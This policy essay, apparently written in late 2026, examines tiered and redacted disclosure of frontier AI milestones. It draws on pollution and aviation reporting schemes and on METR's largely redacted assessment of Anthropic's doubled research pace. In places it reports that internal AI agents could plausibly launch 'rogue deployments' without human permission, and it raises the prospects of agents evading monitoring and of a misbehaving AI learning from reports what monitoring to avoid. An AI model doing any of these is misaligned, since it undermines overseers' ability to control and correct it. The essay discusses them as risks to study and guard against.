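In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. It requires large manufacturing plants to report each year how much of several hundred chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures plant by plant. Congress set no new limits on releases. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the reporting requirement was a hasty compromise attached to a bill on chemical emergencies, and manufacturers narrowed its scope.

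*Regulating pollution through information disclosure* reports that reported releases have since fallen by more than 45%. Campaigners for disclosure often cite this kind of fall. Researchers have been trying to find out how much releases actually fell, and how much of that was due to publication.

Some of the reported drop in toxic releases probably isn't real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's own monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the air. A plant can also leave the Toxics Release Inventory without becoming much cleaner. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) studied this problem with data from Massachusetts. Most plants need to report a chemical only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, so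 a plant that goes from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 can stop reporting, and its remaining releases no longer appear in the data.

Companies may also shift pollution to plants that don't have to report it. Power plants in the United States must report their greenhouse gases once they emit more than 25,000 tons. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* found that companies with plants above and below that threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25% to 60% at the others.

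It is also hard to tell whether publication caused the cuts that were real, because nobody has figures for the same plants without the inventory. Bennear (2008) addressed this by comparing newly listed chemicals with chemicals the same plant already had to report. If publication drives cuts, plants should cut the newly listed chemicals faster. The evidence that they did was limited and usually not statistically significant. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, the economist Linda Bui concluded that people had overstated the inventory's effect and underestimated the benefits of ordinary pollution limits. She thought that where the inventory did work, the most likely reason was that state and local governments used the figures.

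Her finding matters to the choice between telling the public and telling only the government, because publication helped by reaching officials outside the agency that collected the reports. A confidential report to the EPA alone might not have reached them.

State governments could also make the figures easier to use. *Information Disclosure Policy*, by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, found that plants released fewer pounds of chemicals in states that circulated the raw data, but that the health risk hardly changed. A pound of a mild chemical counts the same as a pound of a dangerous one, so a plant can lower its total without lowering the risk.

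Ordinary people do sometimes react. When the inventory expanded in 2000 to cover more industries, including fossil-fuel power plants, house prices near the newly listed plants fell immediately, according to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018). Earlier studies had found no such response. But people can also react to a mistake. A ProPublica reporter noticed alarming emissions in the public data for Portland that no other journalist had noticed, looked into them, and found that the story was untrue.

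Publication probably cut emissions somewhat, but by much less than the headline figure suggests. This supports publishing AI milestones with an independent check. Developers would measure themselves, as the factories do, and without an equivalent of the EPA's monitors nobody could tell a real change from a change in reporting. Thresholds would also need care, because a rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation gives a company a reason to do its research with several models just below that amount.

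Public embarrassment works when companies would rather hide a figure, so it would do little about research speed, which developers like to advertise. The inventory is a better model for figures such as the share of changes to training code that no human expert reviewed. A company would want that share to be low and might change its conduct to reduce it.

### Why Congress hid the worst-case accidents

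The inventory covers routine pollution. Under a separate programme, plants that hold dangerous chemicals must file accident-prevention plans with the EPA, including an estimate of how far a gas cloud could spread in the worst case and how many people it could reach. EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* reports that Congress acted because it feared terrorists would misuse this information if it appeared on the internet.

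The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) suspended general access for up to a year while the president wrote permanent rules. Different groups were to get different access:

- State and local officials could use the estimates for plants in their own state, and could ask the EPA for others.
- Qualified researchers, including people from industry and public-interest groups, could have the estimates with the plants' names, but could not pass them on.
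- Any member of the public could see paper copies for a limited number of plants, anywhere in the country.
- Most plants had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to explain the local danger, and then certify to the FBI that they had done so.

Officials who deliberately leaked the estimates faced fines but not prison. A plant could still publish its own.

Before setting the permanent rules, the president had to assess how much online publication would raise the risk of terrorism and how much publication encouraged plants to prevent accidents. The government then opened reading rooms in 2000, where visitors could take notes from the paper files but not photocopy them. Few AI disclosure rules have required officials to weigh both sides like this, and the requirement would be easy to copy.

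Nobody knows whether restricting access to the estimate prevented an attack, since a terrorist who gives up for lack of data leaves no record. The harm is just as hard to measure, because nobody counts the neighbours who would have complained if they could have looked up the estimate at home.

Congress let people near a plant learn that it was dangerous and roughly why, but kept a ready-made national list of the best targets off the internet. An AI developer can likewise announce that a model has a dangerous skill without publishing the prompts that bring it out. Paper files suit AI less well. A chemical tank holds much the same danger for years, so an estimate is still worth reading long after it is filed, but an estimate of what a model can do may be out of date within months. Public meetings suit AI less well too, because a plant's neighbours fit into a school hall, while faster AI research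 will affect too many people to gather.

### How NASA gets pilots to confess in public

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

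The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Crews were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the job of receiving the reports. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes an error or a hazard on a form. A detachable strip carries the person's name and contact details.
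2. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the account and may call the reporter with questions.
3. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it, without saying who reported it.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts take out details that could identify the people involved and put the account in a public database. NASA also prints selected accounts in a monthly newsletter.

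The returned strip gives pilots a reason to file a report. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot whose strip proves that they filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years.

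People are usually less candid in reports that will be published, because the same document shows both what went wrong and whom to blame. NASA separates the two by publishing the account and returning the name to the person who filed it. Other pilots lose very little, since they need to know that a runway sign is confusing but not whom it confused.

The number of reports the scheme receives about a problem doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because people choose whether to report and have most reason to do so when they fear a penalty. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, simulators and more reliable engines arrived over the same period, so nobody can tell how much the reports contributed.

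For AI, the method fits incidents better than milestones. An engineer who saw an agent evade its monitoring could report it to a body with no power over the company, and other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. An accident report helps rivals avoid the same accident but gives them little other advantage. The same is true of most reports of a misbehaving model, provided that analysts remove details of how the developer trained it.

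Hiding the source of a report would be much harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of airliners fly every day, and a report of a missed altitude could have come from any of them. Only about five companies train frontier models, and perhaps a few dozen people work on a particular system, so a manager could often guess who wrote the report. The developer would be even easier to identify, which is also a weakness of Kokotajlo and Ball's idea of announcing milestones without naming the company.

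## Can reports be delayed, summarised or redacted and still do their job?

Just as NASA can publish pilots' reports without their names, a developer could withhold its training methods and still warn people that AI has doubled the pace of its research. It can remove much less if outsiders need to check a safety argument. Delay makes reports out of date. At the rate of progress in late 2026, a report based on nine-month-old test results describes models that can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as those the newest models can handle.

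Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different detail, or the same detail at different times. Anyone designing such a system has to make five choices:

- What does the report contain: the bare fact that a model has reached a milestone, a judgment of the risk, or the evidence?
- Who receives each part?
- How long does each audience wait?
- Who takes passages out?
- Who, if anyone, sees the full text and checks that the cuts were justified?

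Published proposals cover the first two choices much more fully than the last two, on which the law also has few rules. SB 53 lets a developer redact its own public documents and requires it to give reasons, but no official checks those reasons beforehand.

A developer can safely cut more from the public version of a report if a regulator holds the full text, because the regulator could still notice an unjustified cut. Redaction also causes delay. Cotra recalls that lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers to METR's questions before METR saw them, and that redaction came afterwards.

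### Who should get which kind of information?

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed what they call differential disclosure. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal reflects a developer's worries as well as a regulator's. It sorts safety information into three kinds, each with its own readers:

- **Development and deployment**, such as training data, computing power, training methods and how people use the model: government only.
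- **Risks and harms**, such as test results, accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities: government, other developers and independent experts.
- **Mitigations**, such as alignment methods, safeguards and security standards: the same three groups.

In one cybersecurity example, a developer would tell only officials which hardware and cloud providers it trains on. It would tell officials, rivals and vetted experts if its model could find software flaws and turn them into attacks. An incident report would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture and training data.

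Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. Rivals and experts might get some reports without the company's name, while trusted officials would see the name. A company could also report a finding to only part of the government, such as a biological danger to a biosecurity agency. To discourage companies from dropping out, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

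The public does not receive any of the categories. The scheme could help companies avoid repeating each other's accidents, but it would not warn anyone who isn't a recipient.

It is also unclear which category a doubling of research speed would fall into. The developer could report it as a fact about how staff use the model, which only officials would see, or as a dangerous capability, which rivals and experts would see too. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and don't propose a precise boundary. The developer fills in the report, so it would probably choose the category with the narrower audience.

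Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts earlier, before a company trains the model. The paper asks how companies could keep the promises of openness they made at the Seoul summit. It lists eight things a company could share:

1. the expected start and end dates of training;
2. the expected computing power;
3. a description of the training data;
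4. the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold;
5. how the company will watch for risks during training;
6. the location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster;
7. physical, personnel and computer security;
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Belfield gives fairly firm answers about three kinds of information. Companies could publish who will test the model, since they usually reveal this after training anyway. They would tell the public whether their security meets their commitments, and give the government the details. The location of a cluster is harder to keep secret than companies might think, because the largest clusters are economical only for training and their power supply is visible in satellite images. A company should still tell only the government if publishing the location would add to the risk.

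For dates, computing power, training data and expected capability, Belfield concludes that the company's commercial interest and the public benefit "must be weighed against one another". That is reasonable for a short discussion paper, but these are the items companies will most want to withhold, and Belfield doesn't choose who would do the weighing.

Longer training, more computing power and more data tend to produce a more capable model, in fairly predictable proportions. A reader who has all of these figures can check whether the predicted capability fits them, and ask questions if it doesn't, instead of taking the prediction on trust. Redacting one figure can therefore make the others less useful, which a company can easily overlook when it considers each figure separately.

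Belfield also notes a competition law problem that bears on the Kolt scheme. Passing commercial information privately between competitors might raise concerns, but publishing it or giving it to a government shouldn't. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only what is necessary, or by sending the information through a government or another third party.

### When is the next report due?

Kolt and colleagues asked whether companies should report at fixed times or when a model crosses a threshold, and whether officials should be told on a different schedule from everyone else, but they left both questions open. Two papers from 2026 offer answers.

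Charnock and colleagues want developers to report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the documents that accompany a new release, because a company may use a model for research without ever releasing it. They sort their questions under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Recognising that companies may resist answering all of them, they pick four to start with:

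- Which worrying behaviours do you watch for in your models, and what will you do if you see them?
- How do your internal models' abilities differ from those of your public ones?
- What safety measures protect your internal models?
- What share of changes to your training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Answers to the second question would reveal a jump in hacking skill but might not reveal a doubling of research speed, because the question covers what the models can do, not how much faster the company now works.

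To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies take the confidential summaries they already write for California and New York, remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest. Some items, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, link the deadline to the developer's own safety case. Their procedure has three steps:

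1. The developer asks whether any internal system is riskier than every system it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes it harder to rule out bad goals.
2. If so, the developer asks whether its last safety case still holds. The case should cover the means, motive and opportunity for harm, by the AI itself or by a member of staff. If any of these has increased, the developer sends the regulator a new case within 14 days. It can limit the update to the parts that changed if the rest still stands.
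3. If the old case still holds, the developer reports once three months have passed since its last report. This report can mostly repeat the previous one.

A company might find on 10 December that an unreleased model has doubled the company's research pace. Delaney and colleagues treat a model's real contribution to AI research as evidence about its means, so the doubling would weaken the old safety case, and a new one would be due by 24 December. Under the California schedule, the company's next summary would be due on 1 March and might not mention the doubling.

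Unlike a fixed test score, a trigger of this kind doesn't require companies and regulators to predict which score will matter, because any change that undermines the argument counts. The quarterly report also picks up a series of small changes that no single alarm would catch.

The weakness is that the developer decides whether its own argument has failed. A vague safety case is hard to refute, so a company can avoid the 14-day deadline by writing one. Even careful people can disagree, as Anthropic and METR did over whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the company's view prevails, the regulator waits for the quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues add that changes may be frequent enough to tempt companies to rush their reports.

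### What does a delay cost?

A delay of three months means more when AI is improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of the length of task that models can complete at about 3.6 months. Suppose that the length keeps doubling at a steady rate. If T is the doubling time and d is the age of a report's figures, both in months, then

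current task length = reported task length × 2^(d/T).

The last term is the factor by which the old report understates what models can do. For figures six months old, it is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The table covers three ages that span Kokotajlo's 2025 guess of how long developers take to announce a new capability. It also includes results for a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025.

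| Age of the figures | Understatement, doubling every 3.6 months | If the report gives 10 hours, the current length is | Understatement, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 32 hours | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 57 hours | 2.4 times |

At the slower rate, a six-month delay did as much harm as a three-month delay does now, so a fixed waiting period does more harm as progress speeds up. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting how much growth can occur during the delay. If they wanted readers never to be more than 50% behind, the longest delay would be about two months at the current rate and about four months at the old one.

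Figures age from the day the developer collects them, not the day it publishes them. If a quarterly report takes a month to write, its figures are four months old by the time the next one replaces it, and they understate task length by a factor of about 2.2. Today's public reviews by outside experts have the same problem. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 113 days later, which is long enough for task length to double on this trend.

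The calculation depends heavily on steady growth. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, the doubling time will shrink and old reports will be more out of date than the table shows. If progress stalls, they will stay accurate for longer. The trend comes from public models, so applying it to internal ones assumes that they improve at the same rate. A model that can do tasks 5.7 times as long also isn't necessarily 5.7 times as dangerous.

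The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the nine-month factor between 4.8 and 6.9. The task lengths were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3, but an error that shifts the old and new lengths by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might make the doubling time wrong too.

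Delay matters most for warnings, because people need time to act on them. It matters much less for accountability, because a court or legislature can still use a two-year-old record of what a company knew and when. Delay may even be desirable for training methods, since rivals gain less from old ones. A developer could therefore publish the report in stages, with the doubling announced within days, the safety argument within weeks and the sensitive evidence much later.

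### How much would leak anyway?

All the proposals above let developers keep their training methods from the public. The AI Futures Project has estimated how well such secrecy would work under Plan A, the deal between the United States and China that it proposes as part of a scenario called AI 2040. The group compares four regimes.

**Total research transparency.** Companies train models and run experiments in special data centres.

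1. Model weights, some training data and a little other sensitive material go into a database that no person can read.
2. Everything else goes into a second database. This includes code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning.
3. Anyone in the world can request material from the second database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report.
4. Whatever leaves is copied to a free public record, at no more than about one megabyte per second in total. People bid for shares of that capacity.
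5. Anyone can buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on the newest models.

The speed limit makes it harder to smuggle out a model. Two terabytes of weights, a plausible size for a large model, would take 23 days to send using the entire connection.

Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers are inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The only things that can leave are reports both sides have approved, model weights going to the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers themselves. The auditors can redact the reports lightly or heavily before the public sees them.

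Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Only model weights leave. Outsiders learn almost nothing about the research, so they have to trust the auditors.

In a full shutdown, the two countries ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power and enforce the ban through declarations and inspections, so there is no new research to be open about.

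The group guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It gives no figure for a shutdown, which would produce no new algorithms. The 67% figure is below 100% partly because some progress consists of better training data, which would stay in the unreadable database. The group calls these estimates very rough and says it has no security expertise, so the ranking deserves more weight than the numbers.

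Filtered transparency lets officials redact every report, but it still leaks about 70% as much as publishing nearly everything. The group expects most of that leakage to come from people, who can remember ideas and share them outside work. Cutting the leakage to 14% would mean confining the researchers, and then no outsider could examine a safety case.

The group still recommends total transparency, even though it would leak more information than the other three options. Leaked algorithms would help secret projects, but the group worries more that regulators would make worse decisions if independent experts couldn't see the research. It also thinks that protecting algorithms from the best state hackers is incredibly difficult, so secrecy would take a lot of effort and might fail. And if rivals could see every new method at once, a company would gain little by racing to find one.

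The group relies mainly on the treaty to limit the damage from leaks, because it would slow the discovery of new algorithms and leave less to steal. Without a treaty, companies would publish their methods as fast as they found them. Some critics think even Plan A does too little to stop research that might find a far more efficient way to train AI, and under total transparency everyone would learn of any such discovery. Cotra likes the idea of total transparency but considers it unlikely, because the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

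The case for publishing every algorithm therefore doesn't apply in 2026. The leak estimates concern methods, so they aren't evidence against publishing milestones either.

### Can a reader tell that something is missing?

A redacted report shows readers where information has been removed, which a summary does not. By that measure, a heavily redacted report can be better than a summary, even if the summary contains more information.

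The proposals differ in how clearly they show readers what has been withheld. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level public reports, redacted in some cases, but set no rule for marking what is missing. They partly make up for this by asking every developer the same four questions, so readers will notice if a developer leaves one blank. Kolt and colleagues fix in advance which categories of information each group receives, so experts would know that officials had received training details that the experts had not, but not what those details were.

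The clearest rule comes from Delaney and colleagues, who say a developer that leaves out a type of evidence on their list should explain why it would be uninformative. Otherwise, readers can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions. But these standards apply to the report for the regulator, so a developer could still drop the explanations from the public summary, though the rule would be easy to extend to it.

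Even with a perfect list of questions, a missing answer can be marked only if someone asked the question. Cotra writes that METR had to decide in advance which questions mattered for risk and justify each one to the companies. That left no room for open requests, such as asking the companies for a detailed description of how they train their models.

Describing a redaction sometimes reveals what it hides. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without giving away what had been removed. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving AI might also read the report. If a public report named each kind of monitoring that the developer had redacted, the AI could learn what to avoid.

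A reviewer can say how much a redaction matters without revealing what it covers. METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose whether its findings depended significantly on information that Anthropic had redacted. Readers can then trust a conclusion less if it depends on redacted evidence, without learning anything that would help a rival.

### Does the developer alone decide what is sensitive?

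| Design | Who gets what | When | Who redacts | Who reviews the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Officials get everything; contributing developers and vetted experts get risks and safeguards | Left open | Developer, within set categories | Nobody in particular; approved auditors might look for false reports |
| Belfield | Public gets whatever is safe to publish; home government gets the rest | Before and during training | Company | Nobody in particular |
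| Charnock and colleagues | Public gets summaries; regulators and trusted evaluators get detail | On significant change, or every 90 days | Developer | Nobody in particular |
| Delaney and colleagues | Regulator gets a near-complete report and a confidential annex; public gets a summary | Within 14 days if the safety case fails; otherwise quarterly | Developer | Nobody in particular, but the regulator has the fuller text |
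| Filtered transparency | Auditors see all the research; public may get redacted reports | When auditors report | Auditors | The United States and China each approve the report |
| Total research transparency | Everyone sees nearly everything | Almost immediately | Fixed rules | Monitors from both countries |

In the four designs that could work without a treaty, the developer decides what to cut from its reports. Charnock and colleagues accept this, writing that companies will decide what to publish until people understand the risks of disclosure better. They also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later.

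That may be true of outright lies, but a company can leave out an awkward fact without lying. Developers redact information because it would help a rival or an attacker, or because it would embarrass them, and only the first motive deserves protection. Charnock and colleagues note that admitting to little human oversight could attract scrutiny from the public and regulators. They suggest that a fuller version of their fourth question, which would count the defects reviewers found, might belong in private summaries because it could reveal gaps in oversight. But those gaps are among the things the public would most want to know about, and a rival could do little with them.

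A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the two motives apart. METR was nearly in that position with Anthropic's August risk report, since it received both the private and public versions. But Anthropic could also redact METR's review, so METR could tell readers that passages were missing but couldn't restore them. A regulator that held the full text could have the power to restore them. Delaney and colleagues write that companies shouldn't use confidentiality alone as a reason to withhold important safety information from a regulator with the proper legal authority, but they don't suggest that the regulator should also decide what the public may see.

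Two changes would make the developer's choice of what to withhold less final. Lawmakers could list in advance what a company may withhold, such as weights, training recipes and the details of safeguards, and treat everything else as public. Each redaction could also expire on a set date unless the company persuaded the reviewer to extend it. A manager who expects people to read a passage in two years has less reason to hide it just because it is embarrassing.

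However, each month of review adds about 21% to the understatement at the current doubling rate. The developer could avoid this delay by publishing its redacted version immediately. The reviewer would then compare it with the full text and order the developer to restore anything it had no good reason to remove.

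## What did the public learn when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence?

On 5 November 2026 the public learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public could also read METR's margin of error and some of the data behind the conclusion, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. This is the best-documented trial of tiered disclosure so far. An outside assessor saw far more than the public did, and the developer decided how much the assessor could pass on.

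### What could Anthropic remove?

METR published its current approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under this approach, a company may redact non-public information from METR's report. In a statement at the top of the report, METR discloses any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

Under an older agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, but it did neither. Sixteen days later, under narrower terms that let it redact only non-public information, it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. The change may reflect what the evaluators had seen rather than greater secrecy. The October review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it probably contained little that a rival could use. For the November assessment, METR had seen detailed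 records of how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator with deeper access gives the company more to cut, so a report without redactions may only mean that the evaluator saw less.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. According to the report's redaction statement, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

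METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant, and the companies removed some supporting details that METR did not flag. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

METR could not offer that reassurance in the statement on the November assessment, but it supplied a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions is described either in that table or at the relevant point in the text, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

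### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

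*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's fuller list. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The list includes measurements from pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, when it improves by trial and error. It also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model.

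*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though it could decline individual requests. The evaluators worked from records and interviews, however, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They had run tests on internal models themselves in the spring, but in November they relied on scores Anthropic gave them.

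One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

Most of METR's evaluators estimated that Anthropic's pace on clearly specified tasks in October 2026 was about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. A year's work would achieve what used to take about 16 months at 1.3 times the old pace, or three years at 3 times. A government would prepare very differently for those two cases.

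### Where the factor of two comes from

Readers can follow one part of the estimate fairly closely. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose in two periods:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

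The main result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Three other things could move the result:

- **The statistical model.** Under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR reported that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.
- **Which companies to count.** When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.
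- **The starting period.** Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rise look bigger. For example, if its scores had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9. If its normal pace was really 13 points a year, the same rise to 19 would give only about 1.5.

With the unreleased internal models included, the chart shows the faster trend continuing. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. No outsider could have ruled that out by watching product launches.

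The figure itself was less of a surprise, because Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in one of its Haiku models' system card (the document a developer issues with a new model). METR's work raised the estimate to about 1.9 and gave readers a second opinion.

### How much of the speed-up was AI?

METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its computing power faster.

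The interviews gave some idea of what had changed. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so staff left some ideas untried, and that with AI's help they now test far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

METR also reported informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and Brinsa notes that it describes people's own work, not the progress of the company's models. The figure would attract headlines, but it is about six times METR's estimate for the company, so publishing it without the evaluators' explanation would have misled people.

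The evidence that would do most to settle the 80% figure is harder to see. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Releasing everything would therefore not have produced agreement, but it would have let other scientists try their own interpretations, which they can't do with a description of a missing chart.

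### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second general risk report, covering February to July 2026, on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating, partly because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

Readers of the public version learned that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. They also learned that AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that day.

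METR received a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa compares the two:

| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI doubled the speed of research? | "not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Which way might the estimate be wrong? | No comparable statement | More likely too high than too low |
| Could the true figure exceed 2? | No comparable statement | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

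METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the measures that Anthropic uses as an early sign of acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, and the private caveats pointed in both directions. But a reader of the public version would have thought the company was clearly short of doubling, when the company itself thought it might already have passed it. Anthropic's usual reason for withholding information doesn't apply here, because a rival learns nothing about training a model from the words "it seems plausible". The public had only the firmer wording for 83 days, until METR published its review on 5 November.

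METR's later estimate doesn't prove the August sentence wrong, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Suppose the pace did double and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that extra help, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation is rough, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025, and faster research doesn't turn into better models at a fixed rate. But it shows how Anthropic and METR could both be roughly right, even though newspapers reported that one had contradicted the other.

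They did disagree about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed. Cotra, who was not on the assessment team, went further and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It therefore agreed with METR that the threshold now applied, without agreeing that the July models had crossed it.

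Declaring a threshold early is the cautious choice, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so in a document that could expose it to lawsuits. But its statement depends on forecasts. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, while the public had only the company's word for what it expected.

### What could a reader check?

| Claim | What a reader could examine | What a reader had to trust |
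|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | METR's alternative analyses and the trend for released models | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| The overall pace about doubled | The benchmark result and the range of 1.3 to 3 | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
| AI caused about 80% of the increase | Remarks from interviews and the staff polls | METR's judgment between competing explanations |
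| No bottleneck has appeared that would stop further acceleration | Very little | METR's reading of an analysis that Anthropic redacted |
| Risk from the July models was low | The public August report and METR's review | The private version and other internal data |

The claim about bottlenecks matters most for the future. The doubling may be temporary if research is about to run short of computing power or good ideas, but otherwise the pace could double again. Mowshowitz lists the absence of bottlenecks among METR's central conclusions and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. He infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make public. He may be right, but readers can't confirm it, and METR's own remark about multiple interpretations is a reason for caution.

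Anthropic would have had a good reason to redact this analysis, because competitors could use a list of what limits its research to decide where to spend their money. But legislators could use the same list to judge how much time they have to act. A rule that sorts each fact as either "useful to rivals" or "useful to the public" would therefore handle it poorly.

METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra's standard is that readers should be able to form their own view from the evidence, and the assessment meets it on the benchmarks but not on most of the rest.

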